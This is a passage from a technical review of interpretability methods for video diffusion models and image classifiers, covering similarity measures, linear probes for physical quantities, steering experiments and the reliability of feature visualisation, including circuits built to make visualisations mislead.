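where N is the number of videos. If every video shared three of its ten neighbours across the two spaces, the score would be 0.3. Random lists would score about 0.01. The measure needs no training, and the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

For both models, agreement with the captions was highest at 60% noise. In Wan 2.2 it peaked about a quarter of the way through the layers. In Veo 3 it peaked twice, with a dip in the middle layers. The team suspects that these layers compress the information but leaves this open. Agreement was also stronger for Veo 3 than for Wan 2.2, and the team concludes that better generators have richer representations. This comparison is weak evidence for that, because it covers only two models, which differ in size, data and design.

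The 60% figure may also be imprecise. The paper's other experiments use noise levels of 10, 30, 60 and 90%, and if this one used the same four, the true peak could be anywhere between 30 and 90%. Because the two models add noise by different formulas, 60% may not be the same amount of noise in both.

The peak does not show when the model decides what to generate. If 60% is Wan's noise level s, the maze runs of Newman and colleagues reached it only after about 31 of 40 steps, long after the elf's route was visible. King and colleagues tested the model on real videos hidden under noise, which it has little chance of recognising when the noise is high. During generation there is no hidden video, and the model can settle on a route at a noise level where its activations would reveal little about a real clip. Averaging over all tokens also discards where and when things happen, which is most of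 what defines a route.

### Colouring one image at a time

PCA can also produce a picture of a single image or frame. Each token is a point, and its first three components set the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. Tokens with similar activations get similar colours, so a dog may stand out in orange against a blue background.

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) object in *Revelio* that such pictures, like attention maps, describe one image at a time, not the model as a whole. They also point out that a well-known PCA study of Stable Diffusion used 20 pictures of human-like figures. When the software computes new components for each image, colours can't be compared between images, so orange may mark a dog in one and the sky in another. Kim and colleagues instead trained sparse autoencoders on activations from whole image collections.

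King and colleagues partly address this objection in their pictures of Veo 3 by computing the components over tokens from the whole dataset, so for a given layer and noise level, the same colour means similar activations in every video. The pictures show rough shapes at high noise and finer detail at lower noise. The middle layers look noisier, which fits the dip in agreement. But three components can still hide a distinction that the model relies on, as one component did in the rolling-ball example.

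### Moving through the space

A plot contains only the videos that someone put into it. To see what lies between two points a and b, researchers can generate it by linear interpolation,

z = (1 − t)·a + t·b

with t rising from 0 to 1. This causes trouble when a and b are grids of starting noise. Each number in such a grid has a variance of 1, but halfway along the line the variance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. For the 2,096,640 numbers in the five-second Wan clip, random noise has a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of about 1,448, and this varies by only about 1 from seed to seed. The midpoint has a length of about 1,024, which random noise would practically never have. As *Versatile Transition Generation with Image-to-Video Diffusion* (2025) explains, spherical interpolation avoids this by following an arc. Two random grids are almost at right angles, so both get a weight of 0.71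 at the midpoint and the variance stays at 1.

The same paper notes that the noise space of a diffusion model is not organised by meaning, unlike the latent space of a GAN, an older kind of generator. This is compatible with Newman and colleagues' conclusion that the initial noise largely encodes the elf's route, because the noise can determine the route in each maze even if no single direction in noise space means "take the upper route" in all of them.

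*From Prompt to Progression* (2025) describes a related technique, moving along a direction to make something change gradually over a video from one prompt to another, say from a green leaf to a red one. The direction is the difference between the noise the model predicts with the second prompt and with the first, scaled to length 1. It depends on the current noisy latent, so an arrow for "redder" would point a different way at each place on the map.

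If the leaf gradually turns red, the intervention is evidence that moving in that direction affects its colour. A smooth change doesn't show that the model represents colour along a straight line, or that it uses this direction without intervention. Fading one clip into another pixel by pixel is also smooth, and requires no model. *ELROND* (2026) measured 700 interpolations between concepts in the text input of an image generator. Images along such a line can appear to change smoothly, yet the paths curved strongly in the space of CLIP, an image-and-text network. Equal steps in the generator's input space are therefore unequal in CLIP's space.

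A smooth change may not be possible for a decision such as the elf's route. A clip halfway between the upper and lower routes would show two faint elves or one walking across a lake. If every clip along the line is a valid solution, the route has to jump at some value of t. Finding that value would show how large a change in that direction is needed to switch the route, which is closer to explaining the decision than a gradual transition would be.

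## Do the activations hold physics that the videos do not show?

Generated videos often look realistic but still break physical laws. To study this, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple moving shapes. In the easiest task, a ball moves sideways at constant speed, and the model continues the video from its first three frames. One of their larger models, trained on 3 million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012. That is almost perfect, since measuring the ball's speed in the simulator's own videos gives an error of 0.010. But for balls with sizes or speeds outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably lowered it. The models seemed to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a rule. For instance, after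 training on fast balls that moved in either direction, a model could make a slow ball turn back after the first few frames.

Newer models still have this problem. Kneifl and colleagues reviewed the physics benchmarks published up to September 2026 and found that generated videos consistently look plausible but fail under closer inspection. One of these benchmarks, CaliBench, compares how often chance outcomes occur in generated videos with how often theory predicts they should. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes two simpler tests, one where a ball hits a cup and one where a ball hits two blocks of jelly, and concludes that current video generators can't reliably replace even a simple simulator.

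Kang and colleagues judged their models only by the videos, because they considered a model's internal knowledge inaccessible. Linear probes give some access to it. If the activations contain the right speeds and forces while the video is wrong, the model computes the physics but fails to use it. If they don't, the model fails earlier, at computing the physics.

### How a probe is fitted and checked

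Take the 200 videos of rolling balls from Kneifl and colleagues, each with a known speed q. For every video, we average a layer's activations over some set of tokens, which gives one list of numbers h. The probe predicts the speed as a weighted sum,

q̂ = w·h + b

and fitting it means choosing the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (q − q̂)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes this method ridge regression. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could match any 200 speeds exactly, including made-up ones.

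For the same reason, a probe's score on the videos used to fit it means little. Kneifl and colleagues divided their videos into five groups, fitted the probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. All frames of a video stayed in the same group, so the probe could not score well by recognising a video it had already seen. Their score is

R² = 1 − Σ (q − q̂)² / Σ (q − q̄)²

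where q̄ is the average of the true values. If the true speeds are 2, 4 and 6 and the probe predicts 3, 4 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average to 8, so R² is 0.75. Always predicting the average gives 0, and a probe that does worse than that gets a negative score.

Two controls help interpret a high score. The first is to shuffle the labels across videos and fit the probe again. Kneifl and colleagues got an average R² of −0.056 this way, so their procedure doesn't produce good scores when the labels don't match the videos. The second is the baseline mentioned earlier, which fits the same kind of probe to the model's input.

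A linear probe gives better evidence than a large network that the video model has computed the ball's speed, because a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the model's activations. A large enough network could work out the speed from the raw pixels, so its success would not be evidence about the video model.

### Running the sampler backwards

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati and colleagues tested whether activations distinguish possible events from impossible ones. They used the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks, which pair each possible video with an impossible version. In the impossible version, for example, an object may vanish behind a screen, change shape while hidden, or pass through another object.

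The models under study did not generate these clips, so the team had to reconstruct activations for them. They encoded each clip and ran the sampler backwards, from the clean latent towards noise. With the noise level s and velocity v from earlier, one reverse step of size h is

x at level s + h = x_s + h·v(x_s, s)

The software reverses each step using the velocity at the cleaner end, because it hasn't yet reached the noisier end, whose velocity an exact reversal would use. The two velocities are nearly the same if the step is small. When the team ran the sampler forwards again from the recovered noise, it reproduced the original clip with minor artefacts.

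They averaged each layer's activations over all tokens and fitted a separate probe for every layer and noise level. Halfway along the path, the probes on the small Wan 2.1 classified 81.27% of the videos correctly, averaged over its layers and the categories of both benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure was 71.36% for a version of V-JEPA 2, an encoder, which analyses videos but cannot generate them. V-JEPA 2 is trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video, which many researchers expected to be a better way of learning physics. CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B also scored higher than all four encoders in the comparison.

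Averaging over layers favours a network that keeps the information readable across its layers, so the ten-point lead doesn't mean that Wan's best layer is ten points better than V-JEPA's. The lead disappears on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, where generators and encoders all scored between about 55% and 68%.

The probes could predict numerical values as well as yes-or-no answers. On Kang and colleagues' simulated videos of a thrown ball, they recovered the starting position almost perfectly from all three generators' activations. R² for the starting velocity was 0.88 with Wan and at least 0.99 with the other two.

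The figures above come from reverse runs of 100 steps. With 20 steps, the recovered noise still reproduced a video that looked right, but the accuracy of Wan's probes fell from 0.82 to 0.57, which is hard to explain. Accuracy nearly returned to the 100-step level with 40 steps, and a more accurate solver recovered part of the loss with 20. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical information belongs to the exact path the model would follow with infinitely small steps. They argue that adding random noise to a clip takes the latent off that path.

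However, Kneifl and colleagues added random noise and still read speed and direction almost perfectly. With a deterministic sampler, every noisy latent lies on some path, though perhaps one that leads to a slightly different video. Random noise also gives the network inputs like those it was trained on, whereas 20 coarse steps may produce latents that are unusual for their noise level. The network might compute less useful activations from these unusual latents, which would explain the drop even if the exact path has no special role, but nobody seems to have tested this.

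### What the latent already contains

Probes on the autoencoder's clean latents scored 50%, which is chance, and a t-SNE plot completely mixed possible and impossible videos. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the transformer itself constructs the physical signal. The plot adds little evidence, because the transformer's activations didn't separate cleanly in t-SNE plots either, even though probes on them scored well.

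The chance score is also weaker evidence than it looks. A simple example is one spot in the picture over four frames, marked 1 when an object is there and 0 when it isn't. The possible videos are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1. In the impossible ones, an object appears from nowhere (0, 0, 1, 1) or vanishes (1, 1, 0, 0). A linear probe gives each frame a weight. Whatever the weights, the scores of the two possible videos have the same total as the scores of the two impossible ones, so the probe can't rank both possible videos above both impossible ones. The absolute change between frames does separate them, since it is always 0 in the possible videos and is 1 at some point in the impossible ones.

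*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) found much the same in real latents. Ghorbani encoded the 360 IntPhys development videos with Wan 2.1's autoencoder and tried several linear probes, some of which kept the order of the frames and a coarse grid of positions. None picked the possible video in a pair more than 55% of the time. But a linear probe on the absolute changes in a 4 by 4 grid was right for 77.9% of pairs, and for 79.6% when it also had the original grid values.

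The latent therefore contains information about plausibility, but in a form that a linear probe can't use. The latent must contain it because the transformer computes all its activations in the reverse runs from the clean latent and the prompt, and a calculation can't add information about the video that its inputs lack. The transformer can make the information easier to read, and may make it much easier. Ghorbani's probe classified only 62.1% of single videos correctly, compared with 81.27% for Wan, although the two figures cover different sets of videos.

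### Exact quantities from a simulator

Kneifl and colleagues used probes to predict numbers rather than "plausible", a vague label that a probe could predict from some side effect of how the impossible clips were made. Besides the rolling balls, they rendered 200 videos of balls colliding and 200 of a ball thrown through the air. They probed the activations of the tokens around the object in large versions of Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0.

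The table gives R² when noise makes up half of the latent, averaged over ten layers. The second number in each cell is for the same kind of probe on the model's input (the noisy latent and the clean first frame).

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| Its direction, left to right | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
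| Gravity acting on a thrown ball | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.30 |
| Its launch angle | 0.95 / 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.83 / 0.18 |
| Total momentum in a collision | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Angle at which two balls approach | 0.54 / −0.05 | 0.33 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.05 |

Gravity and launch angle show the transformer's contribution most clearly, because a linear probe can hardly read them from the input, even when the input is nearly clean. The approach angle is hard to read from every model's activations and unreadable from Open-Sora's. The probe also reads rolling direction and total momentum no better from Open-Sora's activations than from its input. A thrown ball's slight sideways drift is also read poorly, with an R² of 0.49 in Wan and 0.20 in CogVideoX.

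At the highest noise level tested, 0.99, the probe on the input did no better than chance for any quantity, but the rolling ball's motion could already be read precisely from the activations. The network can combine thousands of numbers that carry a faint trace of the ball, which largely cancels out the random noise. In Wan and CogVideoX, the quantities were most readable while the latent was still very noisy, which fits the evidence that a clip's motion settles early in denoising. In Open-Sora, they became readable only around the middle of the noise range.

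The simulator set gravity to a random value between 0.14 and 0.26 m/s², about a fiftieth of its strength on Earth, so that the ball would stay in the air. A probe that recovers these values shows that the network encodes how sharply the ball's path curves in the clip it receives, but not that the network contains a law of gravity. Kneifl and colleagues note that their probes recover physical states and don't test whether the laws connecting those states hold.

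### Where the information sits

The probes worked best on a small disk of tokens around the object, which makes up 1 to 2% of the clip. For gravity, they reached an R² between 0.61 and 0.92 with the disk, compared with 0.13 to 0.23 with an average over all tokens.

The software used the simulator's data to make the disk follow the ball, so the disk's path alone could reveal the ball's direction. To test this, the team moved a disk of the same size on the opposite side of the picture, as a mirror image of the ball. A probe on the tokens in that disk could still partly read the directions, so the path does reveal some information. But this probe did clearly worse than the one on the ball's own tokens, and its score dropped sharply when the team fixed the mirrored disk in one place.

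Probes could predict gravity from the tokens of a single latent frame, with an R² between 0.41 and 0.81. A single picture cannot reveal gravity, because it shows where the ball is but not how its speed changes. A latent frame covers several frames of video, so it could contain some information about motion, but probes on the clean latent frame reached an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12. The transformer must therefore have gathered information from other frames and stored it at the ball's position, presumably through attention.

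The collision videos show the same mixing across time. Tokens from before the impact carried a good deal of information about the ball's speed after it. In Wan, a probe on these earlier tokens reached 80% of the score of a probe on the later ones. The later frames were in the input and every frame can draw on every other, so this isn't a prediction of the future.

A probe might also have learned something about the scene instead of the physics. Kneifl and colleagues therefore fitted probes on one scene and tested them on scenes with a checkerboard in place of the wooden floor, a can in place of the ball, a side view, or five balls in place of two. The probes' predictions were still strongly correlated with the true values, with a median correlation of 0.90, although the median R² was only 0.16. A constant error can greatly lower R² without affecting the correlation. If the true values are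 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is perfect but R² is −149.

The team then used ten videos from the new scene to correct only the probe's scale and offset. This raised the median R² to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only to 0.30 for Open-Sora. Open-Sora had matched the other two on most quantities in the original scenes at low noise, so a good score on held-out videos of the same kind doesn't guarantee that a probe will generalise.

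### Why the rankings disagree

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, also compared a generator with encoders. Their results are mixed, although other papers cite them as evidence that V-JEPA is best. They tested linear probes and attentive probes, which include a small transformer and see all the tokens separately. On IntPhys 2, a scene with two possible and two impossible clips counted as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. On MVP, a set of nearly identical video pairs, the probe had to classify both videos in a pair correctly, which happens by chance 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage correct at each model's best layer.

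| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video (generator) | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

The generator ranks at or near the top on both benchmarks with linear probes, but last on both with attentive probes. Esmati and colleagues used only linear probes, so the two studies agree where they overlap, and in both, LTX scores about level with the encoders on IntPhys 2. The ranking depends on whether we measure what can be read directly from the activations or what a small trained network can extract from them. Some of these numbers are also uncertain, because the IntPhys 2 test set has 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's attentive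 score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points between training runs.

The signal looks much fainter in model-generated videos. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) added noise to clips from several text-to-video models, which people had rated for physical common sense, and probed CogVideoX-2B's activations on them. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen plausible clip scores higher than a randomly chosen implausible one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best layer reached 0.638, and a larger trained scorer reached up to 0.68.

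Esmati and colleagues suggest that adding noise directly weakens the signal. That may contribute, but Kneifl and colleagues did the same and got excellent scores, so the choice of videos probably matters more. Benchmark pairs differ in one clear event, whereas generated clips go wrong in many ways at once and people disagree about them.

Tang and colleagues checked whether their probe had only learned to recognise which model made a clip, because the activations cluster strongly by source. Probes fitted and tested on clips from one source scored above chance, with AUCs from 0.534 to 0.712. When fitted on one source and tested on another, they averaged only 0.538, barely above chance. The probes may therefore detect the typical faults of a particular generator more than violations of physics in general. Visual quality doesn't seem to be the explanation, since removing the part of the activations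 that correlates with a quality score hardly changed the result.

Even a weak signal can save computation. The researchers started four runs for each prompt, scored them at two points during denoising and dropped the worse half each time. This takes 120 passes through the network, compared with 200 for finishing all four runs. On CogVideoX-2B, the remaining videos were as physically consistent as the best of four finished ones and took 37% less time to produce. Selection helped little on the larger CogVideoX-5B.

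### Do the activations know more than the output?

Esmati and colleagues say in their subtitle that video models "know more than they show". To show this, they would need to compare a model's activations with its output from the same run, but neither team's probes, theirs or those of Kneifl and colleagues, do that. Both teams gave the models finished videos from a benchmark or simulator. Their results show that a network's activations can reflect the physics of a video it receives. That doesn't mean the network can generate correct physics, and the benchmarks show that it often fails to.

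Ghorbani made this comparison directly in a related kind of model, which turns a sentence into the movements of a human figure. These models output joint positions, so one can calculate exactly whether the body is balanced or how fast it falls. Like video models, they use their activations to estimate the clean output at every denoising step. Together with the noisy input, the activations therefore always hold at least as much information as the estimate. The question is whether the activations reveal anything about the final movement that an equally good method would not find in the estimate.

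A fifth of the way through denoising in one model, Ghorbani found no information about the figure's final balance in a layer's activations beyond what the estimate already contained. The activations at first seemed to hold more, because a linear probe on them predicted the balance with an R² of 0.85, while calculating it directly from the estimate gave 0.78. But a flexible readout trained on the estimate reached 0.89, and adding the activations did not improve it. To check that the method could detect a real gain, Ghorbani planted a small artificial signal in the activations, and the readout found it.

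The one clear exception was the speed at which a jumping figure falls, where adding the activations raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43. The advantage shrank in later steps and had nearly gone by 60% of denoising. So the activations can temporarily hold information that is not yet in the estimate, but in these models they rarely do.

Video models may differ because they are larger and their outputs are harder to read. A comparable test would generate videos of thrown balls, select those in which the ball falls at the wrong rate, and probe the activations for the correct rate when the decoded clean estimate shows the wrong one. If the probe also returned the wrong rate, the activations would match the faulty video and hold no hidden physics.

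### From readable to used

A probe can succeed on information that later layers never use, so these findings need testing by intervention. Esmati and colleagues corrupted one layer at a time with noise and had their probes rate the resulting videos. The layers where noise did the most harm were not the ones where plausibility was most readable. In Wan, plausibility was most readable at layer 22 of 30, but noise did the most harm in layers 0 to 8. In CogVideoX, the first few layers were the most sensitive to noise, and in LTX, both the early and the late layers were. In both of these models, plausibility was most readable in layers past the middle.

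The team infers that the network establishes physical structure early and makes it readable later. That is possible, but damage to an early layer also passes through every later layer and could corrupt the whole clip. The probes were trained to separate possible from impossible clips, and nobody knows how they rate one that is merely corrupted. The experiment is good evidence against treating the most readable layer as the most important, but it only weakly indicates where the network computes the physics.

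Tang and colleagues used their scorer to change videos as well as to select them. At some denoising steps, they shifted the noisy latent to raise the plausibility score. This substantially improved CogVideoX-5B's physical consistency on separate benchmarks. The score therefore tracks something that affects the video, but the generator's own layers may never use it without this intervention.

The steering experiment by Kneifl and colleagues is the clearest intervention. They chose 52 seeds for which the ball rolls left and, during the first quarter of denoising, turned one layer's activations partway towards the probe's direction for "right". For comparison, they left the activations alone and asked in the prompt for a ball rolling right.

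| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball now rolls right, steering | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Ball now rolls right, prompt | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Ball now rolls right, steering to the left | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball still clearly rolls left, steering to the left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

Steering worked better than prompting, but the last row shows that it also damages the clips. Steering a ball that already rolls left further to the left should change nothing, yet in Open-Sora the tracking program could no longer classify the motion in two thirds of the clips. The damage alone never made a ball roll right, so it doesn't explain the reversals, but steering with the same strength in a random direction would have been a useful further control.

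The probes that score highly on gravity, speed and the rest are also a different kind from the probe that steers the video. They use averaged activations and give one direction for all tokens. When the team added such a direction to every token, either the ball kept its course or the video became incoherent. Steering worked only with a much larger probe that has a separate direction for each position in the clip. That probe may contain something close to a picture of a ball on the right-hand side in later frames. Adding it could move the ball by specifying where it appears, without changing any general representation of its direction of motion.

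Results from encoders suggest why a single direction might fail. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 spread the direction of motion over many dimensions, so changing a few of them does not steer it. The direction of motion and plausibility also occupied almost unrelated parts of the activations, although both became readable at about the same depth. They take this as evidence against a compact physical state that the network reuses for different tasks. These results fit the failure of the averaged directions, but they may not carry over to generators because encoders produce no video.

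For rolling direction, there is causal evidence that changing what the probe reads can change the video. Kneifl and colleagues found no working way to steer the other quantities, including speed and gravity, so the evidence for those shows only that a probe can read them. Even for direction, steering shows only that changing the activations can control the motion. To find out whether the model depends on the information about direction, researchers would have to remove it from the activations and see whether the ball still rolls straight. Language researchers call this amnesic probing, and none of these studies tried it on a video generator.

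## Can we make a picture of what one unit responds to?

In feature visualisation, a researcher picks a unit inside the network, and software synthesises an image that makes the unit respond strongly, in the hope that the image shows what the unit detects. The method needs no labels, whereas a probe can only find properties that someone has thought to label, such as speed or gravity. Researchers developed feature visualisation on image classifiers, and most of what we know about its reliability comes from those models.

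### From noise to an image

A unit can be a single neuron, a channel (the same detector applied at every position in the image) or one of the classifier's class scores. Its activation f(x) depends on the image x. The software starts from random pixels and repeats

x ← x + η·∂f/∂x

where η is a small step size. This is gradient ascent. Gradient heat maps display the same kind of gradient, but here the software uses it to change the image, typically hundreds of times in a row.

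In *Inceptionism* (2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented images of this kind as a way to study image classifiers. Two weeks later they released the code as *DeepDream* (2015). DeepDream can start from a photograph, and it changes the image to increase the squared activations of a whole layer. The gradient of a² is 2a, so the strongest activations have the most influence on the change, and patterns that the layer already detects faintly in the photograph become more pronounced.

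For a single unit, plain gradient ascent doesn't work well. As Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show in *Feature Visualization*, it produces an image full of fine-grained noise that excites the unit but looks like nothing in a photograph. The software therefore has to look for

x* = argmax [f(x) − λ·R(x)]

where R(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets the strength of this penalty. One option for R is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a unit's activation is the difference d between two neighbouring pixels, each between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, the best image has d = 1. With a penalty of 5d², the software maximises d − 5d², and the best d is 0.1. That removes most of the noise, but it would fade a real edge just as much.

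Another option is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Researchers can also have a generative model produce the image. This gives the most realistic images, but nobody can be sure which details come from the unit and which from the generative model.

With such constraints, the images for the classifier GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) show edges in the early layers, then textures, patterns and parts of objects, according to Google Research's announcement of the article (2017).

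### Why not just look at photographs?

A simpler way to study a unit is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate it most. Olah and colleagues argue that synthetic images better separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, for instance, so photographs may not reveal whether a unit responds to the eye or the whole face.

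A single synthetic image can mislead as well. For one GoogLeNet unit, the image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images at once, penalising similarity between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

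Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues take such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to visualise.

### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Inception-V1. Ten participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that do the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activates it. The example images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or real photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline.

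In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a second task to test whether people understand what causes a unit's activation. They made two versions of a photograph that strongly activates the unit, placing a plain square where it lowered the activation most in one and least in the other. The 323 online participants had to choose the version that activates the unit more, and each saw only one kind of example.

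Guessing would give 50% in both tasks.

| Examples shown | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Real photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped in both tasks, but never clearly more than photographs. In the first task, photographs also made people faster and more confident, and experts did no better than lay people. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. The test images were also photographs, which could give photographs an unfair advantage as examples, but Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural inputs.

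In the second task, the photographs no longer did better than the synthetic images. Perhaps synthetic images do isolate causes better, and this made up for their being harder to read. But the task may also have been too hard for any difference to show. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Always choosing the version in which the main object stays visible was right 63% of the time, without using any examples.

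### Circuits that fake the picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the synthetic images have nothing to do with how the units treat photographs. Their first method uses a small circuit. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers add a detector E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of image that feature visualisation produces, from the initial noise onwards. Three further units combine these. With a large constant k, we can write them as

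B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

With k = 100, a photograph of a feather with F = 8 and D = 1 gives E = 1, so B = 0, C = 8 and A = 8, the same as the feather unit. Random noise with F = 0.3 and D = 0.2 gives E = 0, so C = 0 and A equals D, the activation of the doughnut unit. Gradient ascent on A starting from this noise therefore follows the doughnut unit's gradient and produces an image of a doughnut, although A responds only to feathers when the input is a photograph.

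The researchers added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, so that each unit's visualisation showed what a different unit detects. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a unit that detects a fixed pattern.

Their second method needs no detector. Synthetic images usually cause much larger activations than photographs, so the researchers gave another network, ResNet-50, extra units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds any seen on photographs. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, but the network's accuracy did not change.

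Either method works only if someone tampers with the network. Geirhos and colleagues think this may rarely be plausible, but a company could do it to hide something from an outside auditor. They present the circuits mainly as proof that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to its normal behaviour.

### What happens in ordinary networks

To see whether something similar happens without tampering, the team compared how an unmodified Inception-V1 processes synthetic images and photographs. They made a synthetic image for each class and measured how well its activations in every layer correlate with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the result so that, for the class "cat", 1 is the similarity between two cat photographs and 0 is the similarity between a cat photograph and a photograph of another class.

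In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that the activations for a synthetic cat were no more similar to those for real cats than the activations for a pizza were. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

I expect some of this difference even from a good visualisation. Photographs of cats share many features that don't affect the "cat" score, and an image containing only the features that affect it would lack the others. But the features that affect the score also have to pass through the middle layers, so a score near 0 there is a bad sign. The check covers only class units, and like the scrambling test for heat maps, it can show that a method is bad but not that it is good.

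### How little the extremes reveal

The team also proved limits on what anyone can infer from a unit's extremes. Suppose we know which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If we always guess the midpoint for a new image, our error is at most half the range. For neural networks in general, including trained ones, no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the rule is off by at least half the range. No rule can even reliably predict whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

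For example, suppose a function of one input never decreases and goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. Its value at x = 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1, because it may jump to 1 almost immediately or stay near 0 until just before the end. If we also know that the function is a straight line, its value at x = 0.5 must be 0.5. But with two inputs, knowing that the function is linear isn't enough. Let f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, where both inputs range from 0 to 1, and a and b are positive and add up to 1. The minimum is always 0 at (0, 0) and the maximum is always 1 at (1, 1), but the value at (1, 0) is a, which we can't work out from the minimum and maximum.

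Of the types of function in the paper's overview, only constants and straight lines with a single input let us reliably predict a unit's activation. If we know a strict enough limit on how quickly the activation changes with the image, we may be able to tell whether it is closer to its minimum or maximum.

The theorem describes the worst case. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, so the units in a real network are evidently more predictable than that. But the theorem means that the images are not guaranteed to show what a unit responds to, so each use needs its own test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the images for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis.

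### Better images

Researchers have since improved the images in several ways. The 2017 method gives noisy results on large modern networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called MACO. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad to very fine. Each wave has a magnitude r and a phase φ, which determines where its crests lie, and the inverse Fourier transform of r·e^(iφ) gives the image. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and adjusts only the phases, so it can't add extra fine-grained noise.

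Fel and colleagues repeated the task with the covered photographs on three networks, with 174 participants. People chose correctly significantly more often with MACO's images than with images from the 2017 method. Results with the 2017 method's images did not differ significantly from results with no images. The study did not include real photographs as examples, so it does not show whether MACO's images help more than those would. They also warn that an informative image might need an unnatural mix of waves, for instance when a network relies on an odd cue.

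*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

f(x) − λ·‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

where g stands for the activations of a chosen layer, preferably an early one. The result exaggerates whatever in the photograph excites the unit. When a network mistook a barber's shop for a truck, the exaggerated image suggested that it had treated a wrinkled curtain as the side of the truck. But the method can also add things that the network never detected. It can turn an iguana into something like a school bus, even though the iguana strongly suppresses the "school bus" score. The paper therefore recommends hiding the parts of the image that a heat map marks as unimportant.

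These images pass Geirhos and colleagues' similarity check. Their activations are even closer to those of natural photographs than the photographs' activations are to each other, partly because the method starts from a photograph and penalises changes in an early layer. People asked to predict a unit's response to similar photographs were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with real examples and 58.4% with accentuated images. The reported p-value for the advantage of accentuation is 0.021, but each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lead over real examples is weak evidence that accentuated images help more.

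*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects photographs, or parts of them, that activate the unit, and records how their activations are distributed in several layers. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution, instead of maximising the unit's activation. This discourages repeated patterns, because an image with twenty dog ears would have far too many high activations in the channels that respond to ears.

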